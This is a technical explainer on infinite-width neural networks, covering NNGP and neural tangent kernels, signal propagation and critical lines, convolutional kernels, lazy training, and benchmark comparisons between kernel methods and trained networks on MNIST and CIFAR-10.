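The correlation changes more slowly, typically over about 20 layers. A correlation of exactly 1 always stays at 1, because identical inputs give identical outputs. For two nearly identical inputs, each layer multiplies 1 − c by approximately

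χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ'(√q* z)²],

where φ' is the slope of the activation function. There are two phases, depending on χ₁:

- In the ordered phase, χ₁ is below 1 and all correlations approach 1. All inputs share the same biases, and these outweigh the differences between the inputs.
- In the chaotic phase, χ₁ is above 1. Large weights drive nearby inputs apart, and every pair of different inputs approaches the same correlation c*, which is below 1.

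Regression with a deep kernel works poorly in both phases. In the ordered phase, all entries of the kernel matrix become equal. In the chaotic phase, all entries off the diagonal become equal, so a new test input is equally similar to every training example, and the kernel can't be used to choose between labels.

The boundary χ₁ = 1 is the critical line. For tanh without biases, it lies at σ_w² = 1, because q* is zero there and tanh has slope 1 at zero, which gives χ₁ = σ_w². Larger biases require larger weights to keep χ₁ at 1.

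*Deep Information Propagation* by Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) measures how quickly the correlations approach their limit. Away from the critical line, the remaining distance shrinks like e^(−l/ξ), where ξ is a number of layers called the depth scale. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.99. On the critical line ξ is infinite, and the approach is slower than exponential. The ReLU example was on this line, because χ₁ = σ_w²/2 for ReLU, which equals 1 when σ_w² = 2. The distance in that example shrank like 1/l².

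Hayou and colleagues show that some activation functions do better than ReLU on the critical line. For tanh and for Swish, φ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), a small enough bias variance, paired with the matching critical weight variance, makes each layer's change to the correlations arbitrarily small. But q* also shrinks towards zero, so the bias variance can't be too small in practice.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than the depth scale ξ. One reason is that the mean squared gradient is also multiplied by χ₁ at each layer as it propagates back from the output. In a deep network, gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues also found that dropout,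 which switches off random units during training, removes the critical line. Two copies of the same input with different units switched off no longer match, so their correlation cannot stay at 1.

Lee and colleagues found that an NNGP's test accuracy follows the same map, even though vanishing gradients can't affect an NNGP, which isn't trained by gradient descent. Across a grid of weight and bias variances, accuracy was highest near the critical line. Away from the line, it fell faster for deeper kernels. Their explanation is that the data affect the predictions only through the difference between Kᴸ and its infinite-depth limit, which shrinks with depth. Once this difference is small compared with the computer's rounding errors, accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

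Deep kernels can still work near the critical line. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the best tanh kernel tested had 50 layers, with σ_w² = 2.97 and σ_b² = 0.97. For these values, χ₁ is about 0.92 and the depth scale is about 11 layers, so the kernel's depth was between four and five times the depth scale.

*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects to explaining these results by "signal propagation", which it says the literature never defines. Data can be highly correlated without having lost information. For example, adding a constant vector to every input can change the correlations drastically, but subtracting it restores the data. This criticism is fair for trained networks, which can adjust their biases, but weaker for kernel regression, where the kernel is fixed and noise or rounding error hides small differences between its entries.

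### Convolutional kernels

Image networks usually have convolutional layers, where each hidden layer has many channels and each channel applies one small filter, such as a 3-by-3 block of weights, at every position of the image. Using the same filter everywhere is called weight sharing. If the image shifts, the activations shift with it, a property called translation equivariance. In a convolutional network, the width n is the number of channels, and the image size stays fixed as n goes to infinity.

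The sums now have a position α as well as a channel, so the kernel compares position α in image x with position α' in image x'. The derivation is the same as before:

Kˡ(x, α; x', α') = σ_b² + σ_w² × the average over β of E[φ(u) φ(v)].

Here β runs over the positions within the filter, u is the previous layer's sum at position α + β in x, and v is its sum at α' + β in x'.

One way to turn the last hidden layer into a single output is flattening, which gives every channel at every position its own output weight. These weights are independent with mean zero, so products of weights at different positions average to zero, and the output kernel contains only comparisons between the same position in both images. If α = α', then α + β = α' + β, so these comparisons depend only on same-position comparisons in the previous layer, and so on back to the input.

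But weight sharing affects only the covariance between different positions. A locally connected network has the same layout as a convolutional one but draws a separate filter for each position, which makes that covariance zero and leaves the same-position covariance unchanged. With flattening, the two networks therefore have exactly the same kernel, as *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) shows. In this limit, convolutional networks lose the advantage of reusing in one part of an image what they have learned in another, which is much of their appeal.

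Pooling brings it back. Global average pooling averages each channel over all D positions before applying the output weights. Every position of one image then meets every position of the other in the output kernel:

K(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/D²) × the sum over all α and α' of E[φ(u) φ(v)].

A small example shows how flattening and pooling differ. Take two one-dimensional images with four pixels, x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and x' = (0, 0, 1, 0), and one hidden ReLU layer with a filter one pixel wide, σ_w² = 2 and no biases. Flattening compares the images only at matching positions, where at least one of them is always zero, so K(x, x') = 0, while K(x, x) = 0.5. Pooling also compares the first pixel of x with the third pixel of x', so K(x, x') = K(x, x) = 0.125. The outputs for the two images are therefore independent with flattening and identical with pooling. Wider filters reduce this contrast because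 the patches they cover at nearby positions overlap.

On CIFAR-10, Novak and colleagues' best fully connected kernel had a test error of 41.1%. The best convolutional kernel reduced this to 32.9% with flattening and 22.6% with pooling. The improvement with flattening can't come from weight sharing, so it must come from comparing small neighbourhoods instead of whole images.

Depth can erase this spatial structure. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* by Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) shows that convolutional networks have the same critical line as fully connected ones, but a separate depth scale for each spatial frequency. This is because the average over β smooths the covariance across positions at every layer. For a one-dimensional filter three positions wide, a pattern that repeats every 4 positions shrinks to a third of its size per layer, even on the critical line,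 while one that repeats every 32 positions shrinks by only 1.3%. Only the uniform part survives at great depth, so a very deep convolutional kernel behaves much like a fully connected one. Xiao and colleagues prevent the smoothing by concentrating the random weights at the centre of each filter. With this change and orthogonal weight matrices, they trained plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers.

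### The cost of comparing positions

Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*, point out that without pooling, the kernel only needs to compare two images at matching positions, so each pair of images needs D numbers per layer instead of D². The average over β is itself a convolution, which standard software computes quickly. Computing one kernel entry takes about as much computation as running the original network once with a single filter per layer.

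The kernel matrix still has many entries, so the total time to compute it for m images and L layers grows as m²LD. The time to solve the regression equations grows as m³, which must dominate for large enough m, but it didn't on MNIST with 50,000 training images. Computing the kernel of a 32-layer residual network took 3 hours and 40 minutes on two graphics processors, while the regression took about 43 seconds on one. The test error was 0.84%, compared with 1.21% for Lee and colleagues' fully connected kernel. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues removed the original residual network's pooling to keep the calculation fast.

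They also drew 10,000 random versions of this network to test how well the infinite limit describes networks of ordinary size. The output distribution was close to the limiting one with about 100 channels in the first layers, but the variances and covariances matched well with only 30. The kernel can therefore be accurate at widths where the distribution is still visibly non-Gaussian.

With pooling, the kernel calculation needs all D² comparisons. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so each pair of images requires about a million numbers per layer instead of about a thousand. For 50,000 training images, that is roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁵ numbers per layer. Novak and colleagues considered this impractical when they first published, and obtained the 22.6% result only later, with the Neural Tangents software library.

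They originally estimated the kernel by sampling. They drew M random networks with n channels each, computed the similarity table of the last hidden layer in each, and averaged the tables. The variance of this estimate is proportional to 1/(Mn), so many narrow networks can replace a few wide ones. Narrow networks also introduce a bias that averaging can't remove, but it was small compared with the random error in their tests. Sampling works for any architecture you can run, even without a formula for its kernel. However, the resulting regression doesn't become steadily more accurate with more samples. Its accuracy drops sharply when the number of sampled channels is about equal to the rank of the estimated matrix, because the matrix is then nearly impossible to invert reliably.

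## Proofs about training: when the kernel stays fixed

The kernels so far describe networks with random weights. There are three ways to fit an infinitely wide network to data, and they are easy to confuse because each one ends in a kernel formula:

- Exact Bayesian inference, which averages over all random networks, gives the regression formula with the NNGP kernel K.
- Last-layer training draws one random network, freezes its hidden layers, and runs gradient descent on the output weights and bias alone. The kernel is again K.
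- Full training runs gradient descent on all the layers. Its kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which can change during training.

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that the NTK stays fixed in the infinite-width limit, under conditions that ordinary networks don't always meet.

### How the outputs move

Call the network's weights and biases w₁, …, w_P. The NTK multiplies the slopes of the output at two inputs and adds up the products over all parameters:

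Θ(x, x') = Σₖ (∂f(x)/∂wₖ) (∂f(x')/∂wₖ).

The kernel Θ(x, x') is large when the parameter changes that raise f(x) also raise f(x'). For the one-weight model f(x) = wx, the slope with respect to w is x, so Θ(x, x') = xx'.

Suppose the training steps are so small that we can treat training as a continuous flow. With the squared loss, each parameter changes at the rate

dwₖ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wₖ.

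By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate Σₖ (∂f(x)/∂wₖ)(dwₖ/dt). Putting the first equation into this one gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

On the training inputs this is df/dt = −Θ(f − y), where f and y are columns and Θ is an m-by-m matrix. The equation is exact for any differentiable model of any size. But the slopes depend on the parameters, so Θ usually changes as the parameters do. If Θ stays constant, the equation is linear and its solution is

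f_t − y = e^(−Θt) (f₀ − y).

The error along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, after dividing Θ by the number of examples. The first eigenvector is almost a constant function, so the network corrects its average error about 42 times as fast as the error along the second eigenvector. They suggest this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns learned most slowly are often mostly noise.

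If Θ(X, X) is invertible, the prediction at a test input x* eventually reaches

f_∞(x*) = f₀(x*) + Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Averaged over random starts, f₀ drops out, which leaves kernel regression with the NTK and no noise term.

A constant kernel amounts to replacing the network with its linearisation, f₀(x) + Σₖ (∂f₀(x)/∂wₖ)(wₖ − wₖ(0)). This is linear in the parameters, though still nonlinear in x, so its squared loss is convex and gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) presents this step from a non-convex problem to a convex one as the basic idea of NTK theory.

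### Computing the NTK

Most proofs use the NTK parameterization, which draws all parameters from a standard normal distribution and puts the scaling into the formula:

f(x) = σ_b b + (σ_w/√n) Σᵢ Wᵢ φ(zᵢ(x)).

The random functions are the same as before, but their derivatives with respect to the parameters are different. The derivative with respect to the output weight Wᵢ is σ_w φ(zᵢ(x))/√n. Multiplying each weight's derivatives at x and x' and summing over the weights gives σ_w² S(x, x'), and the bias adds σ_b². As n → ∞, the total converges to K(x, x'), so training only the last layer gives the NNGP kernel.

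A parameter in an earlier layer affects the output through the sums zᵢ, so its slope contains the factors Wᵢ and φ'(zᵢ). In the product of two such slopes, the terms that pair different units vanish in the limit. The rest is an average of Wᵢ² φ'(zᵢ(x)) φ'(zᵢ(x')), multiplied by the NTK of the layer below, and Wᵢ² averages to 1. The recursion is therefore Θ⁰ = K⁰ and

Θˡ(x, x') = Kˡ(x, x') + σ_w² E[φ'(u) φ'(v)] Θˡ⁻¹(x, x'),

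with u and v as in the NNGP recursion. For ReLU, E[φ'(u)φ'(v)] is the probability that u and v are both positive, which is (π − θ)/(2π). The table continues the earlier example of two inputs at right angles, with σ_w² = 2 and no biases.

| Layer | K(x, x') | σ_w² E[φ'(u)φ'(v)] | Θ(x, x') | Θ(x, x) | Θ(x, x') / Θ(x, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.318 | 2 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.603 | 0.686 | 3 | 0.229 |
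| 3 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 1.060 | 4 | 0.265 |

K(x, x) is 1 at every layer, so the NNGP kernel gives the two inputs a similarity of 0.605 after three layers, while the NTK gives them 0.265. We now train the infinitely wide three-layer network on x alone, with a noise-free label of 2, and predict at x'.

| Procedure | Mean prediction at x' | Variance over random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference | 1.21 | 0.63 |
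| Last-layer training | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| Full training | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Training only the last layer changes the network's output at x' from its random initial value f₀(x') to f₀(x') + 0.605 (2 − f₀(x)). Over many random initializations, the trained outputs have exactly the mean and variance of the Bayesian posterior, so each trained network is a sample from it.

After full training, the output at x' is f₀(x') + 0.265 (2 − f₀(x)). The starting function f₀ has covariance K, but the correction uses Θ. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) points out that the resulting distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when the two kernels are proportional, as they are when the activation function is the identity and there are no biases.

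### Why the kernel stops moving

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single input coordinate,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢx),

with every aᵢ and wᵢ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope with respect to wᵢ is aᵢ φ'(wᵢx) x/√n, so training moves each hidden weight by an amount of order 1/√n. This changes the output by the slope times the movement, which is of order 1/n. There are n units and their changes add up instead of cancelling, so the output moves by an amount of order one.

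The kernel of this network is an average over units:

Θ(x, x') = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢx) φ(wᵢx') + aᵢ² φ'(wᵢx) φ'(wᵢx') xx'].

Each term changes by about 1/√n, so the average changes by at most that order. Bahri and colleagues make the same estimate for the start of training. A proof must also show that the estimate holds until training ends.

With the identity as activation function and one training example, x = 1 with label y, we can solve the whole problem. The output is f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢwᵢ and the kernel is Θ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²), which starts near 2. Their rates of change are

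df/dt = Θ(y − f) and dΘ/dt = (4/n) f (y − f).

Dividing one by the other shows that Θ² − 4f²/n stays constant throughout training. If f starts at 0 and Θ at 2, then training ends with

Θ = 2√(1 + y²/n).

For y = 1, the output goes from 0 to 1 at all three widths considered here, while the kernel grows by 41% at width 1, 0.5% at width 100 and 0.005% at width 10,000. In a wide network, each wᵢ moves by about aᵢ/(2√n), typically 0.05 at width 100 and 0.005 at width 10,000.

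The kernel changes by order 1/n here, less than the estimate of 1/√n. This is because wᵢ moves in a direction that depends on the random sign of aᵢ, so most of the changes to the average cancel. For deep networks, Lee, Xiao and colleagues prove only a 1/√n bound, but the changes they measured in three-layer ReLU networks were closer to 1/n.

Jacot and colleagues prove the result for deep networks by induction, treating each network as a shallower one with another layer on top. If the shallower network's kernel is constant, the units feeding the top layer and the top layer's weights each move by about 1/√n. These movements could reinforce each other, since larger weights produce larger gradients. They bound how fast the movements can grow together and show that the total movement still vanishes as n grows. Yang and Littwin (2021) later used Tensor Programs to prove that the kernel stays constant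 for many other architectures.

### Standard parameterization

In the standard parameterization, the factor 1/√n appears in the initial size of the output weights instead of in the formula. The slope with respect to an output weight is then φ(wᵢx), which is of order one. Adding up n such terms makes Θ grow in proportion to n. At a fixed learning rate, the first step would change the output by an amount of order n.

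Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*, note that this makes the limit useless for regression, but possibly not for classification, where only the sign of the output or which output is largest matters. The kernel then keeps changing at infinite width, even after division by n.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues get a fixed kernel in the standard parameterization by making the learning rate proportional to 1/n, which wide networks need anyway to train stably. The limit differs from the usual NTK. In a network with one hidden layer, the contribution of the input weights vanishes and only the average of φ(wx)φ(wx') remains, so training all the layers has the same effect as training only the last one.

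### Lazy training at any width

Scaling up a network's output can also keep its kernel nearly fixed, even at small width. If we multiply the output of the solvable network by a constant α, the original output only has to reach y/α to fit the label y. Training then multiplies the kernel by √(1 + y²/(α²n)). A network with a single hidden unit and α = 100 therefore keeps its kernel as nearly constant as one with 10,000 units and α = 1.

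Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that this works for almost any differentiable model whose output starts near zero. They call it lazy training, because the parameters hardly move while the model fits the data. For the squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

(initial error) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the slopes)²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the model by α multiplies the second derivatives by α and the squared slopes by α², so the ratio shrinks like 1/α. The output must start near zero because otherwise α would also magnify the initial error. The learning rate must shrink like 1/α², since the kernel grows by α².

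Large initial weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in q layers multiplies the output by 2^q. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to reproduce the outputs of a network with three, using 1,000 examples with 100 coordinates each. The test error rose as they increased the initial weights, until it reached the error of the linearised model.

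They also raised α in VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell and then levelled off. With eight times the usual number of channels, ordinary training reached 89.7% and lazy training 61.7%. But the lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, so part of the gap comes from slow optimisation rather than a lack of feature learning.

For networks with one hidden layer of n units, the infinite-width limit is provably lazy unless the factor multiplying the sum over hidden units shrinks as fast as 1/n. With a factor of exactly 1/n, the hidden units' weights still change during training at infinite width.

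### What the theorems assume

The two main theorems have different conditions.

| | Jacot and colleagues | Lee, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden widths | go to infinity one layer at a time | go to infinity together |
| Steps | infinitely small | infinitely small, or a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max) |
| Training time | any fixed length | unlimited |
| Loss | squared, or another loss whose total error signal stays bounded | squared |
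| Parameterization | NTK | standard with a learning rate proportional to 1/n, or NTK |
| Limiting kernel matrix | no condition for a constant kernel | invertible |

Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting NTK on the training data. The bound on the learning rate is slightly stricter than the critical rate 2/λ_max, above which the linearised model itself diverges.

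Both theorems also assume independent random weights, a fixed depth, a fixed set of training examples, and an activation function whose slope is bounded and continuous. ReLU fails the last condition. Jacot and colleagues doubt that this condition is necessary, and other proofs cover ReLU directly. Jacot and colleagues also prove that the kernel matrix is invertible for distinct inputs on a sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and the activation function is not a polynomial.

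The loss matters because classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the outputs apart even after the network predicts every training label correctly. In experiments by Lee, Xiao and colleagues, a network could drift far from its linearisation late in such training, especially if the network was narrow.

The most demanding assumption is that the width is far larger than the number of examples. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Golikov and colleagues report that the proof by Du and colleagues requires a width proportional to m⁶ for m examples, and that Song and Yang (2019) reduced this to roughly m⁴. Both bounds also grow as the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix shrinks. With 100 examples, m⁴ is 100 million. ImageNet has about a million training images, and networks designed for it are barely wider than 10,000.

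No network in practical use satisfies these bounds. But the bounds are only sufficient conditions, and Golikov and colleagues consider them far too loose, so failing to meet them doesn't show that a practical network leaves the fixed-kernel regime.

### Bayesian inference doesn't change the features either

The hidden layers stay fixed along with the NTK. Jacot and colleagues show that each hidden unit's activation moves by about 1/√n, so the similarity table S stays the same in the limit. Exact Bayesian inference does no better, even though it considers all possible weights instead of following the gradient from one starting point.

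Before we see any labels, the probability that any given hidden layer's table S, for the training and test inputs together, differs noticeably from its limit goes to zero as the network widens. Conditioning on the labels weights each random network by its likelihood, the probability density of the labels given that network's outputs. With normal noise of variance σ², the likelihood is at most (2πσ²)^(−m/2), and its average over all networks tends to a positive number. Conditioning can therefore multiply the probability that S differs noticeably from its limit by at most some constant, so that probability still goes to zero.

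The labels do change the distribution of the output weights, and this change is enough to fit the labels. However, the constant grows quickly with m, so this argument also holds only if the number of examples stays fixed while the width grows.

### The dispute over feature learning

AI alignment researchers have argued online about whether these results mean that NTK and Gaussian-process models of neural networks can't learn features, and what would follow for real networks. The main argument that they can't comes from transfer learning, where people train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another, often with much less data. If the kernel is fixed, the first task changes only the function from which the second one starts. After training on inputs X₂ with labels y₂, the prediction is

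f₂(x*) = f₁(x*) + Θ(x*, X₂) Θ(X₂, X₂)⁻¹ (y₂ − f₁(X₂)),

where f₁ is the function learned on the first task.

Suppose our three-layer network learned in the first task to output 1 at both x and x'. The second task reverses all the labels, and we train on x alone, with label −1. The prediction at x' is then 1 + 0.265 × (−2) = 0.47, but the correct output is −1. A network that started from zero would predict −0.27, so training on the first task made the prediction worse. A network with a fixed kernel keeps the predictions it learned in the first task, but it can't learn to treat x and x' as more similar. If the hidden layers had instead learned to give x and x' the same activations, one example would have been enough to get both right.

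The theorems cover the whole of training. The usual quick argument covers only one gradient step, and critics have fairly objected that this proves little about a fully trained network.

A better objection is that many tiny changes could together form a feature. Jacot and colleagues write that the hidden units have a "significant collective effect", and some weighted sums of activations, including the network's output, do change by an amount of order one. But if n activations each move by 1/√n, the activation vector moves a distance of order one, while its norm is of order √n, and almost every other direction is unaffected.

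In the limit, principal component analysis can't pick out the directions that changed, although the critics expected it to. It finds the main directions of variation in a set of activations, and its results depend only on the table of similarities between the inputs, which doesn't change. Training on the next task uses the same kernel, so it gives the changed directions no special weight either.

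A wide random network can fit any labels on its training inputs if its kernel matrix is invertible. Others argued that such a network doesn't need to learn features because it already has enough of them. But the ability to fit training labels doesn't determine how many examples the network needs to predict well on new inputs. The squared exponential kernel can also fit any labels, and it still needed data covering the irrelevant second coordinate.

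The critics' remaining argument was empirical. Kernel models performed about as well as trained networks on many of the tasks people had tried, so perhaps the kernel captures what matters and feature learning is a side effect. The other side answered that those tasks were simple and that kernels took too much computation on harder ones. The theorems can't settle this, because they don't quantify how close a network of ordinary width is to the limit, or how much accuracy it gains from changes in its hidden layers. They do show that a trained network whose similarity table has changed substantially is outside the fixed-kernel regime, even if a kernel model matches its accuracy.

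## Accuracy contests between kernels and trained networks

The claim that kernels do about as well as trained networks is based on experiments that fit both to the same data and compare their test accuracy. The outcome depends heavily on the architecture. Kernels have often matched or beaten fully connected networks, but well-tuned convolutional networks have beaten the kernels from their own infinite-width limits.

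### Fully connected networks

In their 2017 paper, Lee and colleagues compared NNGPs with fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They treated classification as regression for both methods, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others. For each training set, they used separate validation images to choose the network's depth, width, learning rate and initial variances, and the NNGP's depth and variances. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

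| Training images | NNGP, ReLU | Network, ReLU | NNGP, tanh | Network, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.79 | 92.52 | 92.66 | 92.54 |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.65 | 97.71 | 97.73 | 97.45 |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.75 | 98.64 | 98.79 | 98.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 36.08 | 32.25 | 37.02 | 33.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 47.80 | 45.45 | 47.66 | 44.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 55.66 | 53.13 | 55.58 | 50.34 |

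The NNGP had the higher accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points for an accuracy near 98.7% and 0.5 points for one near 55%. The MNIST results are therefore close to a tie, but the NNGP was clearly ahead on CIFAR-10.

The networks also came closer to the NNGP's accuracy as they got wider. In a separate experiment with 180 five-layer networks, all of which fitted their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, the widest did best on new images. Lee and colleagues found "no salient performance advantage" in the ability to learn representations, which people usually credit for neural networks' success.

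Another possible explanation is that Lee and colleagues were comparing a kernel with networks that behaved almost like kernels. Very wide networks trained with small steps hardly change their features, and the best ReLU network on the full CIFAR-10 training set had three layers of 5,000 units. The study measured the networks' outputs and not their hidden layers, so its results don't show whether the features stayed the same or changed without helping.

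Equal accuracy doesn't show that two methods compute the same function either. Two classifiers that are each right on 55% of the images could both be right on as few as 10%. At 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, both must be right on at least 97.4% of the images, but that is true of any two classifiers this accurate, however they work.

### Finite Bayesian networks

An NNGP and a trained network differ in both width and method of fitting. Matthews and colleagues changed only the width. They compared Gaussian processes with ReLU networks that had three hidden layers of 50 units, and used Bayesian inference for both. No formula exists for the finite network's posterior, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. For one dataset with 100 training points, drawing two million samples took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the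 Gaussian process took a few seconds.

Matthews and colleagues compared Bayesian neural networks with Gaussian processes on six datasets with between 3 and 100 training points, and the two models agreed closely on five of them. On a four-point version of the XOR problem, where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, the posterior means differed by 0.064 on average. The researchers concluded that some published experiments with Bayesian neural networks would probably have given very similar results with a Gaussian process.

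The exception was a dataset of yacht hulls, where the task is to predict a hull's resistance in water from six measurements. With 100 training examples and 208 test examples, the finite network gave the correct answers significantly higher probability on average than the Gaussian process did. The network used noise, weight and bias variances that Matthews and colleagues had fitted to the Gaussian process, which should have favoured the Gaussian process.

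Feature learning could explain this result. The labels can shift a finite network's posterior towards similarity tables that suit the task, whereas an infinitely wide network has a single fixed table. The yacht data had more input coordinates than the other datasets, so there was more to gain from learning which ones matter. But this is one small dataset, and Matthews and colleagues didn't check whether the hidden layers had changed.

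In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2019) makes the general case for finite width. Aitchison uses a toy two-layer network to show that a finite network's flexibility helps when the model's assumptions don't match the data. Aitchison also points out that infinite Bayesian networks perform considerably worse than the best finite networks trained by gradient descent.

### Convolutional kernels and a matched comparison

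Arora and colleagues (2019) found an algorithm for computing the exact NTK of convolutional networks with pooling. On CIFAR-10, the infinite networks had error rates 6 to 8 percentage points higher than their finite counterparts. This was a good result for a fixed kernel, but it did not show which part of ordinary training caused the gap.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, addressed this with the most systematic of these comparisons. They used three architectures, all with ReLU units:

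- a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units
- a convolutional network with eight layers of 512 channels, which flattens its last layer
- the same convolutional network with global average pooling instead of flattening.

For "Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks" (2020), Lee et al. kept their baseline as close to the theory as they could. They trained each network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss, a constant learning rate no higher than the critical rate, and no regularisation. They used small batches because full-batch training took too much computation. They then added common training practices, one at a time and in combination. They also trained linearised versions of the networks, whose kernel can't change, and computed the predictions of the infinite-width NNGP and NTK exactly.

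The table shows test accuracy in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the standard parameterization and the second for the NTK parameterization.

| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 47.82 / 46.16 | 56.68 / 60.73 | 80.26 / 80.61 |
| + centering | 53.22 / 51.74 | 60.82 / 58.09 | 81.25 / 81.73 |
| + large learning rate | 49.07 / 48.14 | 62.16 / 60.73 | 80.93 / 82.44 |
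| + weight decay | 49.82 / 54.27 | 57.15 / 61.30 | 81.67 / 81.17 |
| + weight decay and large learning rate | 55.32 / 55.11 | 62.16 / 76.93 | 83.69 / 82.44 |
| + weight decay and early stopping | 49.82 / 54.27 | 67.07 / 75.85 | 81.10 / 81.17 |
| + all three | 55.32 / 55.44 | 68.99 / 77.47 | 83.01 / 82.43 |
| Ensemble of baseline networks | 58.11 / 58.14 | 67.30 / 71.32 | 84.15 / 85.22 |
| Ensemble of linearised networks | 57.85 / 58.04 | 64.58 / 65.45 | not available |
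| Infinite-width NTK | 58.05 / 58.28 | 66.64 / 66.78 | 76.97 / 77.00 |
| Infinite-width NNGP | 58.61 | 66.69 | 78.0 |

Both kernels beat the baseline network by more than ten points in the fully connected case and by about six to ten points in the flattened case. With pooling, the baseline network beat both kernels by two to four points.

The NNGP did slightly better than the NTK in two of the three columns, and Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found the same tendency on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. The differences here are a point or less, but many people had expected the NTK to do better, because it corresponds to training all the layers, while the NNGP corresponds to training only the last. The NNGP also needs only about half the memory and computation.

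### Why ensembles match the kernels

A trained network keeps some of the randomness of its initial function f₀, while the infinite-width kernels' predictions are averages over all random starts. Averaging the outputs of 64 finite networks trained from different starts (ensembling) raised the fully connected network's accuracy to 58.1%, about the same as the kernels. Subtracting f₀ from the network's output (centering) achieved about half of that improvement with a single network.

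Comparing the two kinds of ensemble also gives an estimate of how much accuracy comes from changes in the kernel. Both have the same architecture and width and average over random starts, but only the ordinary networks can change their kernel. For fully connected networks, the two ensembles' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points. For flattened convolutional networks, they differed by 2.7 points in the standard parameterization and 5.9 in the NTK parameterization.

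With pooling, the linearised network learned too slowly for this comparison. After 14 million steps, it classified fewer than 90% of its training images correctly. The infinite-width NTK is the nearest substitute, and the ensemble of ordinary networks beat it by seven to eight points. Some of that gap could come from the difference in width.

The result for fully connected networks shows that any changes in their features did little for accuracy on this task when the steps were small, but it doesn't prove that the features stayed fixed.

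### Practices that break the match

Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, so it gradually shrinks the random initial weights on which the fixed kernel depends. The noise term in kernel regression with the NTK looks similar, but it penalises the distance of the weights from their initial values.

Large learning rates break the correspondence in a different way. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues tried rates up to 32 times the critical rate, above which linearised training diverges. A network that trains successfully above that rate therefore no longer follows the fixed-kernel equation.

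The combined effect of these practices can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. For the fully connected network in the standard parameterization, a large learning rate added 1.3 points and weight decay 2.0, but together they added 7.5. For the flattened convolutional network in the NTK parameterization, they added 0 and 0.6 points separately and 16.2 together. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues leave open why the practices interact this way.

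The parameterization matters here partly because it changes how strongly a given weight-decay constant penalises the weights. A weight in the standard parameterization equals the corresponding NTK weight divided by √n, so the same constant penalises it n times less. Multiplying each layer's penalty by its n corrects this, and doing so made weight decay more helpful in the standard parameterization.

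With all three practices, the flattened convolutional network reached 77.5% accuracy, more than ten points above its kernels. Accuracy alone doesn't show that feature learning caused this gap, but another experiment on the same architecture gives more specific evidence. Weight sharing has no effect on a flattened network's predictions at infinite width, so if a finite network benefits from it, the benefit must come from something the kernel doesn't capture.

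To look for such a benefit, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues shifted the test images by a few pixels. A wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, so it was not benefiting from weight sharing. A narrower flattened network, with 128 channels and weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly. In the NTK parameterization, flattened networks were also most accurate at an intermediate width.

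### How fair the comparison was

This study's baseline comparison favoured the kernels, because Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues tuned the noise term for each kernel but did not regularise the baseline networks. They show that this term acts much like early stopping, so the networks trained with weight decay and early stopping are a fairer match. In the fully connected case, the kernels still beat the best of these networks by about three points.

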